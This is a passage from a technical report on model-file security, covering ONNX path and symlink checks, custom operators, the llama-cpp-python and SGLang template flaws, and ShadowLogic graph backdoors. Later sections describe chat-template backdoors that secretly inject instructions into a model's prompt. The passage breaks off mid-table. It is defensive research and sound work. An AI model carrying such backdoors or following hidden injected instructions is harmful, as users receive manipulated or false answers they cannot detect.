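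The two scores for CVE-2024-27318 differ in the same way. HiddenLayer, which found the flaw, gave the lower one. A company that sorts its updates by score should first check which of the two situations applies to it.

### ONNX Runtime and the Hugging Face cache

The fixes in the ONNX library did not protect ONNX Runtime users, because ONNX Runtime has its own code for external data. Safety's *PyPI* lists all ONNX Runtime versions before 1.24.1 as vulnerable to absolute paths and paths that climb to parent folders. *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (yuslepukhin, 2025) fixed this almost three years after the first entry for the ONNX library. The new check followed any symbolic links to find the file's real location, then compared that location with the model's folder, one path component at a time.

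ONNX Runtime's check that a model's weights are inside the model's folder soon rejected harmless models. Hugging Face's software caches the contents of downloaded files in a folder called "blobs" and gives each version of a model a separate folder of symbolic links to them. The link to a model's weights therefore led outside the folder from which the user had loaded the model, and ONNX Runtime stopped with an error. In February 2026, two developers reported that this had broken the loading of Hugging Face models, which one of them called a very common practice. yuslepukhin refused to remove the check but offered to let users list allowed folders.

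ONNX Runtime's *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)*, released in version 1.24.2, took another approach. If the data file's real location is outside the folder from which the user loaded the model, ONNX Runtime now also checks whether it is inside the folder that holds the real model file. In the cache, both real files are in "blobs", so the model loads. A link to Ana's private notes would still fail, unless the notes were in one of those two folders.

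The developers also had to fix how ONNX Runtime handles models that a program passes to it as bytes in memory. Such a model has no folder of its own, and according to ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes*, the earlier check did not properly validate paths with ".." in this case.

The ONNX model checker onnx-doctor has a rule, *ONNX025*, that reports an error if a data file is a symbolic link or a folder. This is reasonable for an archive from a stranger, but in a Hugging Face cache, where data files are symbolic links, it would report every ONNX model with external data. In such a cache, a scanner should follow each link and report only those that lead outside the downloaded model's files.

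### Scanning the package or opening files safely

As with labels.txt, a scanner that receives only the model file can't tell whether weights.data is a regular file or a link. An attacker can replace the regular data file in a harmless package with a link without changing the .onnx file.

A scanner that receives the whole archive can check for symbolic links without unpacking anything, because ZIP and TAR archives record which entries are links and where they lead. TAR archives can also record hard links. But the result applies only to the archive as scanned. If someone later replaces weights.data with a link on Ana's disk, the result is out of date even though the model file hasn't changed.

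The loader can check a path later than any scanner can, but this still leaves a gap before the file is opened. Older ONNX code checked the path in C++ and then opened the file in Python. This time-of-check to time-of-use flaw let an attacker with access to the folder swap the file for a link between the two steps.

ONNX's *External Data Security* describes how the library now tries to close this gap when it reads external data:

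1. It follows all links in the path and confirms that the real location is inside the model's folder.
2. It rejects the data file if it is a symbolic link.
3. It rejects the file if the file system counts more than one name for it.
4. It opens the file in a way that does not follow links, and checks it again once it is open.

On recent Linux systems, the fourth step is a single request to the operating system, which opens the file only if the path stays inside the folder and contains no links, so an attacker has no chance to swap the file. On older systems, ONNX opens the file without following a final link, then confirms that the open file is the one it checked. In both cases, the C++ code passes Python the open file instead of its path, so Python doesn't have to look up the path again.

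Only one loader has all of these protections. ONNX's own model checker performs just the first three steps because it doesn't open the data files, so the gap remains when a user checks a model and then loads it with another program. A related library, onnx-ir, also leaves a short gap, according to ONNX's description of its security. By default, onnx-ir skips every check, because it runs them only if the programmer tells it which folder the model is in.

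Strict rules can also block harmless files. The ONNX library rejects all symbolic links to data files, so it would refuse models in the Hugging Face cache that ONNX Runtime accepts. Counting a file's hard links can't distinguish an attack from a tool that saves space by storing identical files once under several names. If someone makes a hard link to a harmless data file, the original also stops loading until someone deletes the extra link.

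| Problem | Scan of the model file | Scan of the whole archive | Safe opening in the loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute or climbing path | detects it | detects it | refuses it |
| Symbolic link in the archive | misses it | detects it | refuses it |
| Link created after the scan | misses it | misses it | refuses it |
| User has an old or different loader | still works | still works | gives no protection |

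A company can use both and reduce what can go wrong between them. After scanning a package and rejecting any links that lead outside it, the company can copy the contents as regular files into a new folder that only the loading service can write to. Nobody else can then replace a data file with a link before the model loads.

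## ONNX custom operators: models that name code they do not contain

As with custom operators in TensorFlow, an ONNX model that uses a custom operator contains only the operator's name. The code is in a separate compiled library, and the model does not give a path to it. A scanner can therefore report that the model needs outside code, but not what that code does.

### How a node identifies its operator

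Each node in an ONNX graph has a field for the operator's name, such as MatMul for matrix multiplication, and a field for its domain, the collection the operator belongs to. Two organisations can therefore use the same name for different operators. The model's opset_import list identifies each operator set it relies on by domain and version number. Under the ONNX specification, a loader must support every operator in the listed sets or reject the model.

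Most standard operators belong to the default domain, whose name is an empty string, though people also write it as ai.onnx. A second standard set, ONNX-ML, adds machine learning methods that don't use neural networks. Anyone who creates another set must give it a domain, preferably a reversed web address such as com.example.

A scanner should look up each operator's name, domain and version together in its list of standard operators. Checking the domain alone is unreliable, because developers have sometimes put custom operators in the default domain. ONNX Runtime's *Fix issue with schema lookup where there are custom ops* repaired a fault that this caused and stopped ONNX Runtime's own tests from doing the same. The list also has to be recent, because a scanner with an older one would report the newest standard operators as custom. The default operator set had reached version 28 by ONNX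 1.23.0, according to ONNX's *API Reference*.

### How ONNX Runtime finds the code

ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* describes how a program supplies the missing code:

1. A developer writes the operator in C++ and compiles it into a shared library, which is a .dll file on Windows or a .so file on Linux.
2. The user's program gives ONNX Runtime the path of this library.
3. ONNX Runtime opens the library and calls its RegisterCustomOps function, which adds the new domain and operators to the program's settings.
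4. The program loads the model, and ONNX Runtime matches each custom node to a registered operator.
5. When the model processes an input, ONNX Runtime calls the operator's Compute function.

The library's code first runs in step 3, before the program has loaded the model. It is machine code with all the permissions of the user's program, so it can open files or use the network as well as do arithmetic.

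If nobody has registered the library, ONNX Runtime stops at step 4 with an error that names the missing operator. A custom node is therefore harmless by itself, unlike a Keras Lambda layer, which includes its own code.

ONNX Runtime uses components called execution providers to run models on particular hardware, and ONNX Runtime's *[EP ABI] Add CreateCustomOpDomains() API for plugin EP to register custom ops* lets separately installed providers supply their own operators. An application that lets ONNX Runtime choose the provider gets these operators automatically, without the user registering a library by hand, so the same model and application can work on one computer and fail on another.

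ONNX Runtime once had an operator, PyOp, that worked more like the function references in Keras files. A PyOp node named a Python module and class, and ONNX Runtime called that class during inference. ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)* shows that this required a specially compiled build and a module on Python's search path. Sun's *Delete pyop* removed the code because it didn't work with the latest version of NumPy. A scanner should still report PyOp nodes, since someone may be running an old build.

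### The library is the risk

Suppose Ana downloads a model that finds objects in laser scans. The instructions tell her to also download a library called libpoints.so and register it. If the library is malicious, it can copy her private files as soon as her program registers it, even if the model is harmless. A scan of the model would give the same result whether or not the library is malicious.

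An attacker could therefore publish a useful model mainly to get people to install a library. Ana should treat the library like any other program from a stranger. She can check who publishes it, run a malware scanner on it or, preferably, review the source code and compile it herself. Machine code is usually harder to analyse than Python bytecode, and no checker can be perfect for either.

The model doesn't contain a fingerprint of the library. ONNX Runtime will use any registered operator that fits the node, so a review of one version of libpoints.so doesn't cover the next. Ana's company should approve an exact file and prevent others from replacing it.

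A custom operator can also hide a second model from an ONNX scanner. In an example from ONNX Runtime's documentation, one node's settings contain a complete model in the format of OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. The custom operator unpacks this model and runs it with OpenVINO. ModelAudit has a scanner for OpenVINO files, but Promptfoo doesn't list models inside ONNX nodes among the things it checks.

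### Sorting three unfamiliar nodes

The simplest rule reports every node whose domain isn't standard. Such a node may need a separate library, but there are two other possibilities.

The model may define the operator itself as a model-local function, which is a named group of nodes inside the model file. A node that calls the function looks like one that calls a custom operator. If the function uses only standard operators, it needs no outside code.

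An operator's code may also come with the loader. ONNX Runtime's *Contrib ops* explains that operators in the com.microsoft domain are part of ONNX Runtime by default, so anyone who has installed ONNX Runtime already has their code. Other loaders may not recognise these operators.

Here is an invented model with one node of each kind:

```
nodes:
  operator: NearestPoints   domain: org.example
  operator: Brighten        domain: org.example
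  operator: Inverse         domain: com.microsoft

functions defined in the model:
  org.example / Brighten:   Mul, Add, Clip
```

The scanner finds none of the three in its list of standard operators. It then searches the model's functions and finds Brighten, which uses only standard operators to multiply its input, add a number and limit the result to a fixed range. Next it checks a list of the operators built into ONNX Runtime and finds Inverse, which inverts a matrix. NearestPoints is in neither place.

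| Node | Where the code is | Result of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| NearestPoints | in a separate library | report, with the name and domain |
| Brighten | in the model file | accept after checking the function |
| Inverse | in ONNX Runtime | accept if the user has ONNX Runtime |

The first two nodes both use the domain org.example, so the scanner can't tell them apart by domain and has to look for a definition of each operator. It also has to check the nodes inside each function, since a function can call a custom operator or another function. Like a SavedModel, an ONNX file stores functions separately from the main graph. ONNX's *Subgraphs and functions* warns that a search of the main graph won't visit them, even if it visits every subgraph inside a node.

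ONNX's specification allows a loader to replace a function with its own implementation of the same operator, usually a faster one. A scan can show that Brighten needs no outside code, but a user who has registered a library with its own Brighten operator may run the library's version instead.

A scanner should also avoid reporting a model just because it lists an unfamiliar domain. A model can list a domain without using it, in which case it needs no code from that domain. ONNX Doctor has a rule for these unused domains.

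### EPContext nodes and compiled files

A scanner that accepts every com.microsoft operator would let through EPContext, which needs its own check. Some hardware can run a model only after it has been compiled, a slow step that can take tens of minutes for a language model. ONNX Runtime can save the compiled result and represent it in the ONNX file with an EPContext node.

According to ONNX Runtime's *OnnxRuntime EP Context Cache Feature Design*, this node's ep_cache_context setting contains either the compiled data or the path of a file that holds it. The embed_mode setting is 1 for data and 0 for a path, and the loader assumes 1 if it is missing. But ONNX Runtime normally writes a separate file when it creates such a model, so a scanner should expect both embedded data and separate files.

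The path in an EPContext node is relative to the model's folder and, like an external data path, could lead outside it. But it is stored as a text attribute of the node, and ONNX Runtime's documentation distinguishes the compiled file from external tensor data. A scanner that checks only the paths in tensors will therefore miss it. The ONNX library's path checks don't help either. The threat model that ONNX (2026) published for the library covers paths to external tensor data, while ONNX Runtime and its execution providers are responsible for the file that an EPContext node points to.

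ONNX Runtime leaves much of the checking to the execution providers. Its *Crypto support* treats names in ep_cache_context as untrusted and includes sample code that rejects absolute paths, parent folders and links that lead outside the model's folder. This code is only an example for people who write providers, and according to its comments, they should add their own sandbox and size limits.

Two providers for Nvidia hardware can restore weights to a compiled model saved without them, and both needed a fix to their own path checks. According to ONNX Runtime's *Fix path traversal in TensorRT EP RefitEngine*, developers had deliberately switched off path checks for most uses of this feature, so a malicious model could read arbitrary files. In one provider, the code for EPContext models also had an inverted condition.

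Even if the path is safe, a scanner can't treat the compiled file as an ONNX graph, because its format depends on the hardware maker's software. ONNX Runtime recommends giving the file a name ending in .bin, but Promptfoo's list of the .bin types that ModelAudit recognises doesn't include this one. A scanner should report the EPContext node, its path and the provider it requires, and state that it did not read the compiled part of the model.

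The changes in *Crypto support* let an application supply the compiled data from memory or an encrypted store instead of an ordinary file. If it does, a scanner that receives the model folder will find the name but not the data.

ONNX Runtime won't load the model if the user lacks the required execution provider (EP). The ONNX Runtime change *Improve error message when EPContext node is not assigned to an EP* added the name of the provider that created the node to the error message. This helps users but may also encourage them to install whatever the model requires.

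### What scanners report for ONNX files

ModelAudit's documented checks cover custom operators, paths to external data, tensor sizes and file sizes that don't match the contents. Promptfoo doesn't mention EPContext in this list. ModelAudit runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13, but Promptfoo packages its optional ONNX component only for 3.10 to 3.12. The command `modelaudit doctor --show-failed` shows whether any scanners are unavailable.

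Another scanner, Layerfault, has a rule called LF-ONNX-CUSTOM-OP. The rule should report the test file in Layerfault's *onnx-custom-op*, a tiny ONNX model with a non-standard domain. This tests whether Layerfault detects an unfamiliar domain, but not whether the rule can tell a custom operator from a model-local function or an operator built into ONNX Runtime. The latter two are likely to cause false positives.

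The ONNX library's own checker, check_model, looks for models that break the format's rules. Loading a model doesn't run the checker, so a program has to call it explicitly. ONNX describes the checks as best-effort and warns that a model can pass with nodes that don't follow the specification, so passing is little evidence that a model is secure.

### ShadowLogic: a backdoor made from standard operators

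A model can also give harmful answers without any outside code. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique that adds a backdoor to a model's graph. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that starts only under conditions an attacker has chosen (the trigger). The model's answers can no longer be trusted, even though it doesn't run a program or open a private file.

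HiddenLayer first altered ResNet, a common image classifier. The researchers added a branch that checks the input for pure red pixels and, if it finds any, changes the model's final scores so that one chosen category wins. They tested 11 pictures with and without a red square. The original model gave the same answer for both versions of each picture. The altered model gave correct answers for the plain pictures but labelled every picture with a red square as a tench, a type of fish.

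The trigger can also be a physical object. In a second test, HiddenLayer altered YOLO, which finds objects in video, so that it failed to detect a person when a cup was also in view. In a third, it altered the language model Phi-3 to replace its answer with a fixed sentence after the user typed a particular word.

These backdoors used ordinary operations such as comparisons, multiplication and choosing between two values. An allowlist of standard operators rightly accepts these operations, because harmless models need them too. For example, an object detector may compare scores to discard weak detections, and a language model may compare tokens (the numbers that represent pieces of text) to skip padding.

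A scanner can check how the operators connect. The red-pixel branch runs from the input almost to the output and bypasses the layers that normally recognise objects, which is unusual for an image classifier. But a branch that changes an answer could be a backdoor or a correction the developer wanted, and telling them apart requires knowing what the model is meant to do.

For a well-known model such as ResNet, a defender can compare the graph with one from a trusted source and examine any extra branches. Conversion tools can produce different graphs for the same model, so some differences will be harmless. For a new model that only its author has published, there may be nothing to compare it with.

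#### Detecting altered graphs

JFrog has since added a threat category for this kind of attack, *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*. Its page lists three signs: hidden layers that become active under certain conditions, structures that bypass important calculations, and conditional paths that respond to particular inputs. According to JFrog, the danger arises when someone queries the model, not when they load it. The page gives no detection rate or number of false positives.

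HiddenLayer's 2025 *Model Scanner Release Notes* mention new detection signatures for a category called "Graph Payload". A signature describes a known pattern, so it may miss a backdoor with a different structure.

That limitation matters because in *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) deliberately made the added logic resemble normal parts of a language model. When a prompt starts with a particular phrase, their backdoor changes the model's internal values to remove its safeguards against harmful answers. They built it into Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 and reported a success rate above 60%. All three work at HiddenLayer, which also sells signatures for altered graphs.

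Checking the weights is unlikely to help much. ModelAudit has a scanner that looks for neurons with unusual weights, including in ONNX files, but Schulz and colleagues' method changes very few of the model's parameters. Promptfoo also switches this scanner off by default for large language models, because their weights naturally vary so much.

Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either, since it normally changes the weights, not the graph. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) warn in *Persistent Backdoors* that the backdoor also survives conversion to other formats. A defender can use trusted code for the same kind of model to build a clean graph, then copy in only the original layers' weights. This should remove a ShadowLogic branch, but not a backdoor trained into the weights.

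## The llama-cpp-python flaw: GGUF chat templates that could run Python

A GGUF file has no computational graph, so it can't contain file-reading or custom operators. llama.cpp and similar loaders have their own code for each kind of language model and take only the settings and weights from the file. But a GGUF file can contain a chat template, a small Jinja program that the loader runs whenever someone sends the model a message. In 2024, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a popular loader, ran these templates in a way that gave them access to all of Python.

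### The parts of a GGUF file

Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, lists the parts in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | the letters GGUF, the format version, and the number of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | named entries, each with a type and a value |
| Tensor table | the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor |
| Padding | zeros, so that the weights start at a round position |
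| Weights | the numbers themselves |

The loader uses the metadata entry general.architecture, which gives the model family, to choose which of its own code to run. Other entries hold the vocabulary, the licence and the length of the longest text the model can handle. The chat template is stored as plain text in tokenizer.chat_template, so a scanner can read it without decoding it first, whereas the bytecode in a Keras Lambda layer has to be decoded.

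Because the metadata comes before the weights, a scanner can read the template without downloading the rest of the file, which may be many gigabytes. To check the file's structure, it also has to compare the tensor table with the file's actual size. According to Promptfoo, ModelAudit's GGUF scanner checks tensor dimensions and alignment. A scanner should also report any data after the last tensor, since the format doesn't use it.

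NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that a model may have a separate template for tool use, in which the surrounding program calls a function based on the model's output. A scanner should therefore check every template in the file, not just the default one.

### From a conversation to a prompt

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers where each message begins and ends. The markers differ between model families, and the chat template adds the right ones. This harmless template uses an invented format:

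```
{% for message in messages %}
Message from {{ message.role }}: {{ message.content }}
{% endfor %}
{% if add_generation_prompt %}
Reply:
{% endif %}
```

The program gives Jinja a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and some content. Jinja then renders the template by following the instructions in `{% %}`, replacing each expression in `{{ }}` with its value, and copying all other text unchanged. If a user asks "What is a tench?", the result is the line "Message from user: What is a tench?" and then "Reply:", after which the model writes its answer.

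Real templates are much longer. The one for Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines, according to NobodyWho, because it also has to format tools, images and the model's reasoning. Jinja has loops, conditions and variables, so any program that uses these templates needs an interpreter for a small programming language.

### How a template could reach Python

llama-cpp-python is a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, which is written in C++. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flaw in AI Python Package Can Lead to System and Data* names Patrick Peng, also known as retr0reg, as the researcher who discovered the flaw. Its number is CVE-2024-34359, and it affects versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) traces the path from the file to the running code:

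1. A program opens a GGUF file, and llama-cpp-python reads the metadata.
2. If the programmer hasn't chosen a chat format, the package checks whether the file's template matches a format it already knows.
3. If not, it passes the template to Jinja's ordinary environment, which has no sandbox.
4. When the program sends the model a chat message, Jinja renders the template inside the program's own Python process.

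The danger comes from the dot in expressions such as message.content. In Python, even a piece of text is an object linked to its type, and through that type to other parts of the running program. Ordinary Jinja lets a template follow these links with the same dot, so a malicious template can start from a harmless value and reach functions that open files or start other programs.

Security researchers call this server-side template injection. The term comes from attacks on websites, where the attacker inserts code into a template on the server. Whoever publishes a GGUF file can write the whole template, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't need to insert code into an existing template.

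Peng demonstrated the attack by replacing the template in a small Qwen chat model. When a program loaded the model and sent it a question, the template created an empty file on the computer. The attack doesn't involve the weights, so the model can still answer normally.

Both Palo Alto Networks and JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* describe the template's code as running when someone loads the model. But in the llama-cpp-python code that OSV quotes, loading only prepares the template, which doesn't run until the first chat message. So the flaw didn't affect someone who opened the file only to count its tensors. It also didn't affect a programmer who had chosen a chat format by name.

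MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) scores the severity at 9.7 and OSV scores it at 9.6. Both give the same ratings for the individual factors, and the standard formula turns those ratings into 9.6. MITRE's record also includes a May 2024 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed a demonstration of the attack but no use of it in real attacks.

### The fix in version 0.2.72

Peng also wrote the fix, according to the changelog in Safety's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024). Version 0.2.72 renders templates in Jinja's sandbox, which checks each attribute access and function call while the template runs. If a template tries to use Python's internals, Jinja stops with a security error. Ordinary templates still work because they need only the messages and a few text functions.

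The flaw was in the loader, llama-cpp-python, so updating it protected users from malicious templates in GGUF files without changing the models. Checkmarx's *Llama Drama* warned that more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face were vulnerable because they were GGUF files with templates, but having a template doesn't make a model vulnerable.

### One file, several loaders

Whether a malicious template can run Python depends on the program that renders it:

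| Loader | How it renders the template | If the template tries to reach Python |
|---|---|---|
| llama-cpp-python 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 | ordinary Jinja | the code runs |
| llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 and later | Jinja's sandbox | rendering stops with an error |
| llama.cpp's own server and command-line program | a separate Jinja interpreter in C++ | there is no Python to reach |
| NobodyWho's library | a Jinja interpreter in Rust | there is no Python to reach |

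The C++ and Rust interpreters run the same template language, but their values are not Python objects, so a message's content is only text, with no links to functions that start programs. llama.cpp also has an older function with a handful of chat formats built into its C++ code, and a program that uses this function never runs the file's template.

A loader without Python can still have bugs. *llama.cpp Jinja2 Template Parser Stack Overflow PoC*, a page by an individual user on the Hugging Face Hub, reports that a template with thousands of nested conditions crashed llama.cpp during loading in April 2026. The user rates the bug as medium severity because it stops the program but doesn't run the attacker's code. A scanner can detect such a template by counting the levels of nesting up to a fixed limit, as with nested Keras models.

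A scanner on a public site can't determine which of these loaders a user has, so it can report that a template tries to reach Python's internals, but not whether that will work. JFrog's advice on this is now out of date. Its page says the only publicly known case involves old versions of llama-cpp-python, which could suggest that anyone with a newer version can ignore the warning.

### The same mistake in SGLang

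SGLang is an open-source program for running language models on servers. In April 2026, CERT/CC published CVE-2026-5760, a flaw that Stuart Beck had found in SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a search. The function that prepared templates for this feature used Jinja's ordinary environment, as llama-cpp-python had done two years earlier.

The attack again uses a GGUF file with a malicious template, but it depends on more conditions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the template must contain a phrase that SGLang uses to recognise Qwen3 reranking models, and it runs only when the server receives a reranking request. A company could therefore use the model for ordinary chat without triggering the attack. If the server is open to the internet, the attacker may be able to send the request, and CERT/CC considers such servers the most at risk.

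INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives the reranking flaw 9.8 out of 10, slightly more than the llama-cpp-python flaw, even though far fewer people rerank documents than chat with a model. The score measures what an attacker could do under the right conditions and doesn't account for how many users meet them.

SGLang's developers did not respond to CERT/CC, which recommended switching to Jinja's sandbox. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so the developers have probably fixed the flaw since then.

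A user on Hugging Face reported the same mistake in LocalAI, a program for running models on one's own computer. The report concerns a part of LocalAI that takes the template from a separate file, tokenizer_config.json. Nobody seems to have confirmed the report, but many models come with such a file, and a scanner that checks only GGUF metadata would miss a template there. According to Promptfoo, ModelAudit has a separate template scanner that covers JSON and YAML files as well as GGUF.

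### Reading the template without running it

JFrog recommends extracting the template and searching it for suspicious text, such as the names of Python's internal attributes or of functions that run commands. This is quick, but some search terms are very short, such as "os", the name of a Python module, which also occurs in the word "position".

In May 2024, soon after Peng's discovery, Hugging Face searched its site for malicious templates. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covered more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 46,000 of which had a template. The researchers searched each template for suspicious text and also rendered it in a sandbox. The text search flagged about 70 models, few enough to check by hand, and the only dangerous model in the collection was Peng's demonstration.

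Publishers also lose time to warnings about harmless templates. In January 2025, Lewdiculous reported in *R7B* that Hugging Face had flagged GGUF copies of Cohere's Command R7B model as unsafe. Lewdiculous had not changed Cohere's template, suspected that its unusual size had caused a false positive, and closed the repository while the warnings remained. No one in the thread established which rule was responsible.

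A scanner can avoid many of these mistakes by parsing the template, which turns it into a tree that shows what each part does without running any of it. The tree distinguishes words that the template prints from attributes that it looks up. If a template includes the instruction "You may import os in your Python code", the text search will flag it, but a parser will treat it as plain text for the model to read.

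c4nary, an open-source scanner for GGUF files, works this way. PyPI's *c4nary*, its page in the public index of Python packages, reports a test on 192,032 Hugging Face repositories, with one representative file from each:

| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Template analysed | 137,698 |
| File has no template | 52,378 |
| No GGUF file or template | 838 |
| Scanner could not read or parse the file | 1,118 |

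The strictest rules flagged 28 repositories. In 24 of them, the template tried to run code. The names and contents of these repositories suggested that they were tests, demonstrations or research. The templates in the other four altered the model's prompts without running code on the computer. On review, the project found no false positives among the 28.

That is a much better record than the text search's, but c4nary's developers did the reviewing themselves and had already corrected the rules after earlier false positives on real models, so the test wasn't entirely independent. The test also doesn't measure how many malicious templates the rules missed, because nobody has checked the other 137,670 by hand.

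As with Python bytecode, parsing can't always determine a name that the template computes while it runs. Templates that use a loader's own additions to Jinja may not parse, and c4nary marks those for a person to review.

### Rendering the template in a sandbox

The public description of PAIT-GGUF-101, Palo Alto Networks' rule for malicious GGUF templates, includes sample code for checking a file. The code extracts the default template and renders it once in Jinja's sandbox. The result is True if rendering raises a security error, which means the template tried to do something forbidden, and False in every other case.

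The check never loads the model, but it executes an untrusted template, so it isn't a static scan. It relies on the sandbox to protect the scanner's computer. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop a template from looping for a long time, so the check should run in an isolated process with time and memory limits.

Rendering has an advantage over parsing because the sandbox checks the attributes the template uses, including those whose names the template computes as it runs. However, this check covers only the parts of the template that run, and the sample code renders the template without a conversation.

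The check tests little of the harmless template above. With no messages, Jinja skips the loop, and because add_generation_prompt is unset, it also skips "Reply:". The output is empty, and the check returns False without evaluating message.role or message.content.

In llama-cpp-python, a real render also includes the beginning and end markers for a text, any tools the model may use, and a function for reporting errors. Many templates start by checking whether the first message contains general instructions for the model. Without a message, such a template stops with an ordinary error. The sample code ignores that error and returns False, as it does for a template that ran to the end.

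A survey on another PyPI page suggests how much the choice of test inputs affects which template differences are found. In September 2026, the developers of a template-checking tool examined the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from each publisher. They could compare 185 of them with the original model, and 26 of those produced a different prompt. Twenty of the 26 differed on a test conversation that involved tools, including four that differed only on that conversation. A test that never supplied a tool would have missed those four. The survey looked for accidental changes rather than attacks.

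The sample code is only an illustration, and the company's commercial scanner may do more. A better version would render each template with several conversations, some long and some with tools, and would report an ordinary error as an incomplete scan. It still couldn't cover every possible conversation.

| | Text search | Parsing | One render in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the template | no | no | yes |
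| Covers parts that need a particular input | yes | yes | no |
| Can tell printed words from attribute lookups | no | yes | yes |
| Identifies names that the template works out as it runs | no | sometimes | yes, if that part runs |

Parsing is the better first step for a scanner that handles untrusted files, because it covers the whole template without executing it. The scanner can then render any templates that parsing leaves unclear.

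### Why the loader needs the sandbox

Malicious code in a chat template is easier to detect than most threats in Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX files. A SavedModel may legitimately read a file, but a chat template only arranges text and doesn't need Python's internals. A scanner could use an allowlist that accepts ordinary message fields, text functions, loops and conditions, and report everything else. The c4nary results suggest that rules against Python's internals would cause few false positives.

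A sandbox in the loader still protects better than a scanner. It checks each operation as the template runs on the user's real conversation, so it doesn't have to predict which parts will run or what names they will produce. It also covers templates that no scanner has examined, whether they come from a GGUF file, a JSON file or a colleague. The change is small for the loader's developers because Jinja already includes the sandbox.

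Developers have to use the sandbox everywhere they render templates. In SGLang, a single function without it let a template run code. They also have to keep Jinja up to date, because the sandbox itself has had flaws. Jinja 3.1.5 (December 2024) fixed CVE-2024-56326 and Jinja 3.1.6 (March 2025) fixed CVE-2025-27516, both of which let a template escape the sandbox. A server that loads models from strangers should therefore also run with few permissions, so that a template that escapes can read or change little.

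## Chat templates that insert hidden instructions

A sandbox stops a chat template from reaching Python, but it can't stop the template from adding text to the prompt, which is what templates are for. Whoever writes the template can give the model instructions that the user never typed and normally never sees. These instructions run no code on the user's computer, but the user can no longer trust the model's answers.

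Suppose Ana downloads a chat model as a GGUF file and builds a travel assistant with it. Someone has altered the file's chat template so that when a message mentions Vienna, the prompt also contains an instruction to recommend the Hotel Bellevue. A question about Lisbon produces the same prompt as the unaltered template would. Ana could test the assistant for weeks without noticing anything, and if a test mentioned Vienna, she would see only a polite answer that recommends a hotel.

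Many prompts begin with a system message, in which an application's developer tells the model how to behave. Companies train chat models to give this message more weight than the user's. Because the template writes the markers between messages, it can make its hidden instruction look like part of the system message. Programs that check prompts for manipulation usually miss the instruction because they examine the user's message before the template adds anything.

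### Pillar Security's report

Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, a company that sells security tools for AI, described this attack in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025). He altered the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, so that the model added a malicious script when someone asked for a web page but answered other requests, such as one for a joke, normally. Phi-4-mini needs a special template to call functions, so its users have little reason to suspect an unusual one.

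A Hugging Face repository often contains several GGUF files, which hold the same model at different levels of compression. Fogel also found that the website showed only the template from the first file, on the assumption that the others were the same. Someone who read that template and then downloaded a different file could get a different template.

A scanner should read every GGUF file in a repository. The c4nary survey of 192,032 repositories checked one file from each, so it could have missed an altered template in another file.

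### The altered template as a formula

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the attack much more widely. The four researchers work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu. They define the altered template T′ in terms of the original template T, which in slightly simplified notation looks like this:

```
T′(m) = π + T(m)    if u contains τ
T′(m) = T(m)        otherwise
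```

Here m is the conversation, u is the user's latest message, and T(m) is the prompt that the original template makes from the conversation. The trigger phrase is τ (tau), and the hidden instruction is π (pi). The plus sign means the template puts the instruction at the start of the prompt as system text, ahead of anything the application's developer wrote there. In Ana's model, τ is "Vienna" and π is the sentence about the hotel. The comparison ignores capitalization.

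Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same prompt as the original, so the model's answers don't reveal the change. The attack needs only an ordinary Jinja condition and some fixed text, fewer than ten lines in total. Jinja's sandbox allows both, so a loader with the fix for CVE-2024-34359 still runs the template.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a version without the condition. The template adds the same instruction to every prompt and relies on the model to detect the trigger. On tasks such as sorting news articles by subject, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. A scanner needs a separate rule for this version, because the template doesn't check the user's message. But the instruction is in every prompt, so a defender can find it by rendering the template once with any conversation and reading the result.

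### Results for 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model under four conditions, with 500 inputs per condition. In the first experiment, the inputs were factual questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

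| Template | Trigger in the question | Purpose of the condition | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | gives the normal accuracy | 89.6% |
| Original | yes | shows whether the phrase alone changes the answers | about the same |
| Altered | no | shows whether the template does harm without the trigger | about the same |
| Altered | yes | tests the attack | 14.8% |

Accuracy in the two middle conditions differed from normal by an average of 1.7 percentage points. When the trigger is absent, the altered template produces the same prompt as the original, so any difference in accuracy must come from the testing itself. That condition mainly confirms that the researchers built the template correctly.

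The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the original template correctly answered a priest, but with the altered template and the trigger it answered a doctor.

The effect varied between models. Under attack, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 67.6% correctly. In the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, the larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack than the smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions are hidden, though they say they have not shown a causal link.

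#### Links chosen by the attacker

In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a particular web address in its answer. The 500 inputs per condition covered three forms of the link:

| Form of the link | Inputs | Mean success rate | Range across the 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
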